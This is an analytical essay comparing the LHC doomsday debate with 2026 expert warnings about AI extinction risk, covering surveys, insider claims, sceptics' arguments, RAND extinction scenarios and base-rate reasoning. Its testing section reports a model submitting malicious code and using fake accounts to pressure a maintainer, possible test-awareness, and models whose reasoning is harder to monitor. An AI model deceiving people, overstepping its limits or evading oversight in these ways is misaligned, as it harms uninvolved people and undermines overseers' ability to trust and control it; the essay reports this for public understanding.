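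Both exercises predate most of what makes people afraid of AI in 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes "breathtaking leaps" in the past year in what AI can do unsupervised, in hacking and in speeding up AI research. In a smaller, more recent survey, published in 2025, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about the ideas behind the warnings. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas, which suggests that someone can be good at building AI without having thought much about how it might go wrong.

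The table sets the figures from surveys and forecasters beside those that Axios collected from prominent individuals.

| Who | Chance | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | About 0.4% | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 |
| Median AI expert in the same tournament | 3% | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 |
| Median of 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | Extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power | No date in the main questions |
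| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade of 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction caused by AI | No date given |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | Not defined | No date given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date given |

These numbers measure different things, and Amodei's may include many outcomes less severe than extinction. But even the lowest is far from the answer physicists gave about the LHC.

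### The resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within days.

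Similar resignations had happened before, but this one drew a different response from inside the company. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which looks for ways to make AI do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at over 10 per cent within the next decade. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also admitted Anthropic does not yet have a plan. Axios explains that he meant a plan for keeping a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, under human control.

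Others with inside experience said similar things that week. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon's post. He wrote that if anyone builds a superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects "we will permanently lose control of it", and most people could then die.

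Many other people at AI companies shared Coxon and Hubinger's concerns. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. In November Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped believing that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

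We can't tell from the letter or the November report how many employees share Hubinger's estimate. Someone might sign a letter about pacing because of job losses or cyberattacks, and a model can be unsafe to release without being able to kill everyone. Over a thousand signatures are still evidence of widespread concern, though not of an agreed probability, whereas at CERN there was no letter of any kind.

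### Does building AI make someone an authority on extinction?

Philip Ball, a science writer, has given the fullest answer to Coxon and Hubinger. He complains that reporters hardly asked where the two men's claims came from, and assumed that the people making the technology must know best. In his view, the public was ready to believe them because the AI industry has spent years promoting a myth of "super-smart men" whose inventions no one else can understand. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". On this view, the problem is who gets to count as an expert, and arguing over whether the right figure is 10 per cent or 1 per cent doesn't address it.

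In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) gives some evidence that inside experience added little. In his account, CNN asked Coxon to explain how AI could lead to extinction, and Coxon pointed to a recent episode in which an OpenAI model had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Ball says he could have made up that story himself without any inside knowledge. He thinks Hubinger's figure had no basis. He also gives examples of AI's most decorated insiders speaking outside their subjects. He says that Hinton's remarks on consciousness exasperate cognitive scientists, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind left drug developers aghast by forecasting an end to all disease in about a decade.

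Ball is right that training language models does not teach anyone how likely humanity is to die out. Physicists were the right people to ask whether the LHC could make a dangerous black hole, because the answer depended on particles, gravity and stars. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe depends on what future systems can do and on what companies, governments and criminals do with them, and no profession covers all of that.

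But this argument counts against the reassuring experts as much as the alarmed ones. If knowing how to build AI gives Hinton no authority on extinction, it gives none to the builders who say there is nothing to fear, and a science writer has no more authority than they do. The public would then have no experts on AI risk of the kind it had on the collider in 2008.

Ball also leaves out some things that insiders do know. Coxon mainly claimed that his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone and that their employers are racing anyway. He spent three years inside two companies, which is a good basis for both claims. Hubinger works on controlling AI, so he is talking about his own subject when he says that Anthropic has no plan for controlling a superintelligence. That admission deserves much more weight than his 10 per cent figure.

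Cal Newport, a computer scientist, attacks the premise behind the warnings. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence, that nobody knows how to, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. He regards the idea that AI will improve itself until it becomes superintelligent as an old Silicon Valley "trope" that lets people talk about science fiction without discussing technical details. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalls an insider who was wrong, a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

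If Newport is right about the technology, Coxon's warning fails whatever his credentials. But Newport's argument is a forecast of what language models will be unable to do, and such forecasts, including Steven Pinker's, have a poor record. It was easier to dismiss self-improvement as a trope before AI began to speed up AI research. Newport is also an odd person to cite for reassurance. He thinks OpenAI ran reckless experiments that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, expects more "cyber mayhem", and wants outside intervention because he considers the people running AI companies "far too weird" to act reasonably.

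Yann LeCun makes the sceptical case as an insider. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on which today's AI depends. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years at Meta, he calls fears of extinction "preposterous" and compares the people who hold them to an "apocalyptic cult". He traces his disagreement with Hinton to the technical question of how smart language models are, since Hinton thinks they are smarter than he does. Like Pinker, he denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and he cites orangutans as clever animals without that wish.

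LeCun's best argument is an analogy with jet aircraft. Nobody in 1960 would have sent a thousand passengers across the Atlantic on an untested airliner. Engineers made flying safe over decades, through careful adjustments that outsiders could not have followed, and he expects the same with AI. He proposes building in objectives that a system could not violate while carrying out a task, somewhat as laws constrain people. *TIME*'s editors added a note that the trial and error behind safe aircraft had killed thousands of passengers. The analogy is weak here because engineers could learn from each crash only if other people were left to investigate it, and an extinction would leave nobody. LeCun answers that careful testing would catch the danger while it was still small. That could be true, but it is a prediction about how engineers will behave, not a property of the technology.

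His credentials are roughly equal to Hinton's, so a reader who cannot judge the technical dispute has no obvious reason to side with either. Readers in 2008 were in a different position, because no particle physicist of comparable standing disagreed with CERN.

### Who gains from a warning?

Particle physicists had a lot to lose if the public became afraid of the LHC, which had become nearly all of CERN's work. The US Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Supercollider, an even larger machine in Texas, in the 1990s, and Johnson describes the cancellation as the one catastrophe that all particle physicists take seriously. Michelangelo Mangano, who wrote the main safety paper with Giddings, told a conference in Oxford that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place".

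The same physicists assessed the danger. Giddings was not at CERN when he worked on the paper, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting post. Johnson says it would have been "a scandal of epic proportions" if a drug company had relied on a safety review by five of its own employees, who in turn relied on one colleague and a scientist due to take up a visiting post there. CERN's defenders replied that physicists love their children too. Johnson answers that nobody suspected them of wanting to destroy the Earth. The worry was that they would accept a small risk more readily than people who had nothing to gain from the experiment.

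It is much harder to say whether AI companies gain or lose from such warnings. A warning can advertise the product, since a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. It can also distract from fraud, deepfakes and copyright infringement. Ball reports that Jack Stilgoe, a science policy specialist, thinks claims about extinction may provide a "smokescreen" for such problems, whether or not anybody intends it. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a planned sale of Anthropic's shares that could value the company at $2 trillion. According to Axios, some people saw the post as calculated "fear marketing".

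Others saw it as a disastrous blunder, which seems at least as plausible. Companies don't usually try to sell shares by telling investors that the product may kill them and that the company has no plan to prevent it. Within days Senator Bernie Sanders was gathering colleagues for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", and he had proposed a ban on superintelligence, which these companies are trying to build. Marketing also doesn't explain Coxon's behavior. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. Someone who wanted money would have waited until November, though he may have gained in other ways, such as fame.

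Ball does not attribute it all to cynicism. He thinks that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, and Newport has come to believe that commitment to futurist ideas drives much of what the companies do. But people who already fear superintelligence are more likely than others to look for work in AI safety, and they then spend their days with colleagues who agree with them, so even a sincere team does not provide many independent opinions. Johnson had the same worry about CERN, where a close-knit group wanted a particular answer, though in that case the answer was that the collider was safe.

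A motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount a warning, but not to believe the opposite. Suppose someone initially gives an AI catastrophe a 1 per cent chance. If researchers would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 1 per cent. If they are twice as likely to issue them when the danger is real, it should rise to about 2 per cent, and if they are ten times as likely, to about 9 per cent. It should fall below 1 per cent only if researchers are more likely to issue the warnings when there is no danger, and even the marketing theory does not imply that.

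The physicists' reassurance should be judged the same way. They had strong reasons to call the LHC safe whether it was or not, so their word alone was weak evidence. But they also published their arguments, which relied partly on observations of white dwarfs that did not depend on CERN's interests.

### If CERN's staff had said 10 per cent

Imagine that a young physicist had resigned from CERN in August 2008 and announced that his colleagues earnestly believed the collider could destroy the Earth. Imagine that John Ellis, instead of calling the critics "nuts", had replied that he was correct, that the chance of this happening within a decade was over 10 per cent, and that CERN had no plan yet for preventing it. Imagine, too, that a Nobel laureate whose work had made the machine possible had then gone on television and called this figure not unreasonable.

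If physicists had put the risk of the collider destroying the Earth at one in ten, it is hard to believe that CERN would have switched it on that September. The German judges could not have pointed, as they did, to a scientific majority that saw no danger. A one-in-ten risk is five million times the upper limit of 2 in 100 million that Kent thought too high for RHIC, and with today's population it amounts to about 800 million expected deaths. Axios makes a similar comparison with aircraft, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Unlike people facing a risk from AI, those passengers could avoid the danger by not flying on the new planes.

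This is a problem for anyone who cites the LHC as a reason to trust experts over alarmists. If people should have believed CERN's physicists in 2008 because they were the experts, they should also have believed them in the imagined case and stopped the collider. Applying the same rule to AI means trusting a profession that is divided, in which a typical estimate of the risk in 2023 was 5 per cent or more and some of the most senior people say 10 or 20.

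A sceptic can answer that the argument never depended on credentials. In the imagined case, other physicists would have asked Ellis for his calculation. If he had none, or if it failed, they would have been right to ignore him, however senior he was. This is a good answer, and it means the thought experiment does not show that Hubinger is right about AI. But a sceptic who gives it is no longer arguing that we should trust the experts. The argument now rests on the evidence physicists had, which could refute a warning from anyone, including one of their own. Ellis would have had to explain why the white dwarfs are still there. A sceptic about AI needs evidence that is equally hard for Hubinger to explain away.

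## Is there any limit on AI risk comparable to the physicists' limit?

Nobody has found a comparable limit on AI risk. White dwarfs would have disappeared long ago if dangerous black holes were possible, but no known fact rules out an AI catastrophe in the same way. Sceptics have proposed weaker limits. Some argue that humans are too numerous and scattered for AI to kill them all, and others that institutions change too slowly for AI to transform the world suddenly. Both arguments are reasons to think some disasters are less likely, but neither comes close to ruling out a catastrophe. People disagree about whether the lack of a firm limit is a reason to hold back on developing AI.

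### Why the collider limit was strong

Physicists began with theories that decades of experiments had confirmed. They knew how matter slows a charged particle and flows towards a heavy object, so they could calculate what a black hole would do inside the Earth even though nobody had made one.

AI researchers have no comparable theory of the systems they build. Developers design a language model's training process, and the model acquires its abilities during training. According to *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind these abilities. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He hoped for a tool that would reveal the inside of a model as precisely as an ideal MRI scanner, and thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track.

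Some of the leading researchers have since chosen more modest goals. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside the company's models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, team member Jack Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team had stopped aiming to understand the models' internal mechanisms fully, which had proved difficult. It now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but the team does not think these tools are reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

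It is also hard to know when an explanation of a model is correct. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn that several popular methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks that have random settings and have learned nothing.

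A limit on risk does not always require a complete theory. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explains that people normally show something is safe by trying it many times. Nobody can do that with a machine that might destroy the Earth, but cosmic-ray collisions had already served as the trials.

Those trials also had to resemble the feared event closely enough. Johnson complains that CERN's 2008 panel took the Earth's survival as proof that there was no danger, although Giddings and Mangano had conceded that the Earth might not trap every kind of black hole.

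AI has no natural experiments of this kind. As AI Impacts notes, nobody has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans. The nearest natural case is probably our own species, which became much cleverer than the others and has driven many of them to extinction. This is only one case, and humans evolved to compete for resources while engineers can choose what to build, so it proves little, though it is hardly reassuring.

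People have also used AI for years without a catastrophe, which shows that those systems were not the kind that quickly kills everyone. This record is much weaker evidence about more capable systems. The cosmic-ray argument worked because natural collisions were at least as energetic as the collider's, but all our experience of AI is with systems less capable than the ones people fear most.

The physicists also had a well-defined hazard. A black hole has a mass, a charge and a speed, so Giddings and Mangano could go through the possibilities one at a time. They wrote out each step, so anyone who doubted the conclusion could look for an error. *Probing the Improbable* notes that Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap in RHIC's safety case this way. Nobody can check a p(doom) like this when it is given as a number without the reasoning behind it.

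An AI catastrophe could take several very different forms. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), published in *Science*, warns of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. Behrens, Alfour and Miotti sort expert opinion into three doctrines. One is that whoever first builds a sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else, and another is that humanity will lose control of the AI itself. An argument that rules out one of these outcomes may not rule out the other. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that insiders who quote a p(doom) do not all have the same outcome in mind.

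The physicists' limit has another advantage, which is that protons do not adapt to their surroundings. They will collide in 2040 as they did in 2010, so the limit remains valid unless someone builds a collider whose collisions are more energetic than those in nature. AI companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones, and a limit that holds for one model may fail for the next.

Newer models can also be harder to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or another program to inspect. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. And an AI pursuing a goal can look for a way around an obstacle, which a black hole cannot do.

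People also adapt, and could reduce the risk by repairing vulnerable software, restricting a dangerous model or switching it off. But the risk then depends partly on what companies and governments will do, which nobody can calculate from the laws of physics.

### Are there too many people to kill?

It might be possible to find a limit on AI risk even without a theory of AI. However clever an AI is, it would have to kill people by some physical means, and scientists know a good deal about bombs, diseases and greenhouse gases. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes testing this idea with an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy.

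They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They ignored disasters short of extinction and examined three possible means of causing it.

| Means | What an AI would have to do | What the RAND team concluded |
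|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Launch the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold | Cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland |
| Pandemic | Design and spread a combination of pathogens, then reach the communities that isolate themselves | A plausible extinction threat |
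| Heating the planet | Arrange the secret production of a few hundred megatons of gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide | Enough to leave nowhere on Earth habitable |

Humanity's large population gives it a lot of protection against a pandemic. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than about 4,000 people, a disease would have to kill all but one person in every two million. He thinks a combination of pathogens could probably approach that, but the AI would still have to find and kill the people in hiding.

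Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in any of these scenarios: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep going without humans to maintain it. If it lacked even one, the attempt would fail. The need for human maintenance is a serious obstacle for today's AI, because people look after the power stations and data centres it runs on. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team's full report says that this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down if a pandemic killed enough people.

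The study gives good reasons to doubt that humanity would die out by accident or from nuclear war alone, but some of its findings count against the hypothesis it tested. In passages of the full report quoted by The Sociable, the team wrote that it could not "rule out the possibility" of extinction by pandemic. It called the greenhouse gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it could not say how AI would be instrumental in producing them. It also accepted that an attacker might combine methods, such as aiming nuclear weapons at the places where people had survived a disease. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

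CERN's physicists found that the Earth was safe even under pessimistic assumptions about black holes. The RAND team made the pessimistic assumption that AI might try to kill everyone, and could not show that humanity would survive. The team could also examine only the methods of killing everyone that it had thought of, whereas cosmic rays had already tested the effects of collisions like the collider's, including any that no physicist had imagined.

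The Existential Risk Observatory made a similar objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It saw no reason why an advanced AI would restrict itself to three methods. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing nearly everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's population. An AI that had taken control in this way could then take as long as it needed to cause extinction, by any method.

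One weakness of the comparison with Rotterdam is that the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their towns, while an AI would need people or machines to do so. One reader also complained that the reply changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but a permanent loss of human control would also be a catastrophe, and RAND did not try to put a limit on the risk of that.

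### Do institutions slow AI down?

Other sceptics have looked for a limit in what AI can do. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Little more than a year later, AI was speeding up AI research. The essay also conceded that building generally intelligent systems would be "extremely risky" until researchers made progress on alignment. Its reassurance therefore depended on having plenty of time, and AI improved faster than expected.

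The argument that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* is better because it does not require AI to stay weak. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace at which it changes society will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They criticise the many heads of AI companies who assume that a superintelligence would sweep such obstacles aside.

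Kapoor and his colleagues apply the same caution to the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI has made rapid progress on these. They see a growing gap between this progress and AI's performance on long, open-ended work. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the trials as models improve, so they are treating the result as a measurement rather than a permanent limit.

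If they are right, AI is unlikely to transform the whole economy overnight. Any danger that requires hospitals, armies and governments to hand over their decisions to AI would grow slowly enough for people to notice and perhaps respond. This is a real reason to doubt many of the faster disaster scenarios.

Slow adoption offers much less protection against harms that reach people without their agreement. A hospital that refuses to use AI is still exposed to cyberattacks and engineered viruses. AI companies can also use their own models for research without waiting for the rest of society to adopt them. Even a slow change can end badly, since people could give up control over several decades.

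People can also remove these obstacles, whereas nobody can change how fast a black hole grows. Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some of the obstacles, for instance by making drug testing faster and more efficient. They do not present their argument as a limit on the chance of extinction. They want society to rely on many defences against AI, above all on resilience, its ability to withstand harm. This suggests that they do not think slow institutions are enough protection.

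### Who has to prove what?

For people who favour caution, the lack of a limit is itself a reason to hold back, because an unnecessary pause can be lifted later but extinction can't be reversed. Kent wrote that before a collider experiment goes ahead, one would like to be reassured that the chance of a global catastrophe is "very small indeed". On this view, the people who want to run the experiment have to show that it is safe. AI Impacts found that some scientists had asked for a pause in each of the three cases where experts could not agree on the size of the risk.

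If Pinker is right that an expert's probability only reflects how confident the expert feels, quoting a figure such as 10 per cent does not shift the burden of proof away from the people raising the alarm. He also argues that needless precautions can do harm. He blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and points out that fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons was used to justify the 2003 invasion. He adds that worrying about imaginary dangers distracts people from climate change and nuclear war, and that people who believe humanity is doomed may stop trying to save it.

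These harms are serious, and governments that feared a rival's AI might well make similar mistakes. But in both of Pinker's historical examples, a government armed itself or went to war against a supposed enemy, so the examples are weaker evidence against asking a company to test its product or delay the next one.

A sceptic can add that people have introduced almost every technology without first proving a limit on the risk of extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both changed the world. People adopted electricity without first calculating the chance that it would end humanity. The colliders were unusual in having such a limit, so AI's lack of one is not enough to show that it is dangerous.

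This is right, but unlike with electricity, people can describe in some detail how AI might cause a catastrophe. The German judges' demand for a coherent account of the danger seems sensible, and the warning about AI meets it better than the complaint about the LHC did. Vermeer's team, who were sceptics by his account, worked out what an AI would need to exterminate humanity and concluded that somebody could plausibly build such an AI. That is enough to put some of the burden on the developers, even though it doesn't mean that anyone will build one.

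How much evidence we should demand also depends on what the people raising the alarm want done. Vermeer's article in Scientific American recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety. These measures would be worthwhile even if AI never endangered anyone, so they require little evidence that AI is dangerous. A long halt to AI development would do far more harm if the alarm were false, so it requires stronger evidence.

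Vermeer opposes a shutdown because people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and the catastrophe is "highly uncertain". But whether the benefits outweigh the risk depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose the benefits were worth as much as saving 8 million lives. With 8 billion people alive, they would outweigh a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction, which amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, but not a one-in-100 chance, which amounts to 80 million. His team did not estimate the probability, so we cannot tell from its study which case we are in.

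### What has happened in tests

AI systems have already misbehaved on a small scale, whereas no collider has ever produced a small version of the feared disaster, such as a black hole that swallowed a few atoms or a strangelet that converted a speck of metal into strange matter.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported in October that this caused no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model often attacked in AISI's simulations of the situation, even where it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

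This incident was very far from causing human extinction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model was trying to retrieve protected data, as the testers had asked, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. Of the four things on Vermeer's list, it showed part of one, a willingness to deceive people. It had no goal of exterminating humanity, no control over weapons or factories, and no way to keep running without human help.

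The incident gives some support to Yann LeCun's view that testing will catch dangers while they are small. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems and, according to its *Incident Report*, contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. But by then the test had affected people who had nothing to do with it.

Later tests are also hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The models may have had better training, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the test, their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

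## How much should one false alarm lower our estimate of the next danger?

One false alarm should lower our estimate of the next danger only a little. A long run of them should lower it more, provided that the earlier warnings resemble the new one and that nobody has left out the warnings that came true. Both conditions are hard to meet when people cite past false alarms as a reason not to fear AI.

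### A worked example

A short calculation shows how little one case matters. Its numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk.

Suppose someone expects one in ten warnings of a technological catastrophe to be real. Statisticians often describe a belief like this with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. They work like counts of past cases, with a real alarms and b false ones, and the chance that the next alarm is real is

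a / (a + b)

Someone who starts with a = 1 and b = 9 gives the next alarm a 10 per cent chance of being real. Each false alarm then adds one to b, and each real alarm adds one to a. After the LHC, b is 10 and the chance is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. After ten false alarms in a row, the chance is 1/20, or 5 per cent, and after 90 it is 1 per cent. If one of the first ten alarms had been real, the chance after the tenth would be 10 per cent.

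The result also depends on how firmly the person held the belief to begin with.

| Starting belief | Chance at the start | After one false alarm | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately firm (a = 1, b = 9) | 10% | 9.1% | 5% |
| Very firm (a = 10, b = 90) | 10% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Very loose (a = 0.1, b = 0.9) | 10% | 5% | 0.9% |
| No idea (a = 1, b = 1) | 50% | 33% | 8.3% |

Hardly anyone should start with the very loose belief, though a sceptic might prefer it because one false alarm then halves the estimate. Someone with that belief thinks that either nearly all such warnings are false or nearly all are real, and does not know which. But we already know that some warnings about technology were right and others wrong.

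So far the calculation treats all alarms alike. Suppose instead that specialists share the alarm in half of the cases where the danger is real, and in a tenth of the cases where it is not. If each alarm has a 5 per cent chance of being real, then out of 1,000 alarms 50 are real and 950 are false. Specialists share 25 of the real ones and 95 of the false ones, so 25 of the 120 alarms they share are real, or about 21 per cent. Of the 880 alarms they do not share, such as the one about the LHC, 25 are real, or about 3 per cent.

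In this example, one relevant difference more than cancels the effect of ten false alarms. But the size of the change depends on the figures. If specialists also shared a quarter of the false alarms, their agreement would raise the estimate only from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent. AI researchers disagree, so their views should count for less than a united warning would.

### Which past cases count?

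Whoever does the calculation also has to choose a reference class. The table applies the same starting belief (a = 1, b = 9) to four possible classes.

| Reference class | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that the next is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics doomsdays: the burning atmosphere, RHIC, the LHC | 0 | 3 | 8% |
| Technology panics, from a sceptic's list of ten | 0 | 10 | 5% |
| The same list with ten real dangers added, such as asbestos and leaded petrol | 10 | 10 | 37% |
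| Warnings that many specialists shared: ozone loss, global warming, recombinant DNA, Y2K | 2 | 2 | 21% |

The scares over RHIC and the LHC may amount to one false alarm counted twice. Both involved the same feared objects and were answered with much the same cosmic-ray argument, so the second added little to what people could have learned from the first.

The two estimates for technology panics differ only because of who drew up the list. Cases where the danger was real are easy to find. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) opens with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who described the "evil effects" of asbestos dust in 1898. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people there each year.

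The four warnings that specialists shared are closer to the case of AI in that respect, but none of them was about human extinction. Two are hard to classify, and the table counts both as false. An estimate based on these four warnings already accounts for the specialists' agreement, so raising it for that reason would count the agreement twice.

A narrower class resembles AI more closely but contains fewer cases. AI Impacts found only four cases, besides AI, of scientists considering whether their own research might end the world. If we count only warnings in which many of the people building a technology said that it might kill everyone, almost no cases remain, so our estimate stays close to whatever we assumed at the start.

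No formula can settle which class of past alarms to compare with the alarm about AI, but it helps to ask why the earlier ones were false. The LHC alarm was false because of facts about particles, gravity and dense stars, which have no bearing on AI. A sceptic who puts the two alarms in one class must think they have a common cause, such as people's taste for stories about doom. That could be true, but the sceptic needs evidence beyond the LHC case that this taste explains the warnings about AI.

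### Have most past alarms been false?

Two researchers tried to count false alarms about hazards to health and the environment. In 2001, the European Environment Agency had published 14 case studies of dangers that governments were slow to act on. Its editors also wanted examples of needless precautions and asked industry representatives to suggest some, but found none suitable. Some representatives recommended an American publication with about 25 examples, but declined to put forward the strongest half dozen. The editors mentioned Y2K as a possible example.

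Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the agency's second volume in 2013. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, mostly from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the supposed risk, such as with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. For this evidence they used reviews by international bodies where these existed, otherwise national reviews, and failing those, journal articles.

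| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

Two of the four false alarms were about nature rather than technology. In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest. In 1976 it began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The other two alarms were about saccharin, on which the government required warning labels from 1977, and food sterilised with radiation, which it was long reluctant to allow.

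Hansen and Tickner concluded that "fear of false positives is misplaced", but much of this result comes from how they defined a false positive. They counted only alarms that led to regulation. This excludes the scare over the MMR vaccine, even though large studies found no link with autism, and it would also exclude the LHC scare. They also required strong evidence of harmlessness, which is hard to get. For example, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not a cause.

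Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier paper on the same 88 cases for calling highly uncertain risks "real". According to Cox, the researchers sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. If so, they could have classified some nonexistent risks as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

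Even so, the study is a problem for people who rely on lists of false alarms. If all the undecided and unregulated cases were false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 47, only a little over half of the 88 cases. Critics had picked these cases as examples of needless fear, so they were not typical warnings. The share among all warnings could still be higher or lower, since many baseless fears fade before anyone writes about them. None of the cases was a warning that everyone would die, so the study gives no base rate for alarms like those about the LHC or AI.

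### What can it mean that nothing happened?

A disaster may fail to occur because there was never any danger, as with the LHC. Y2K and recombinant DNA research, in which biologists combine genes from different organisms, also led to no disaster, but for other reasons.

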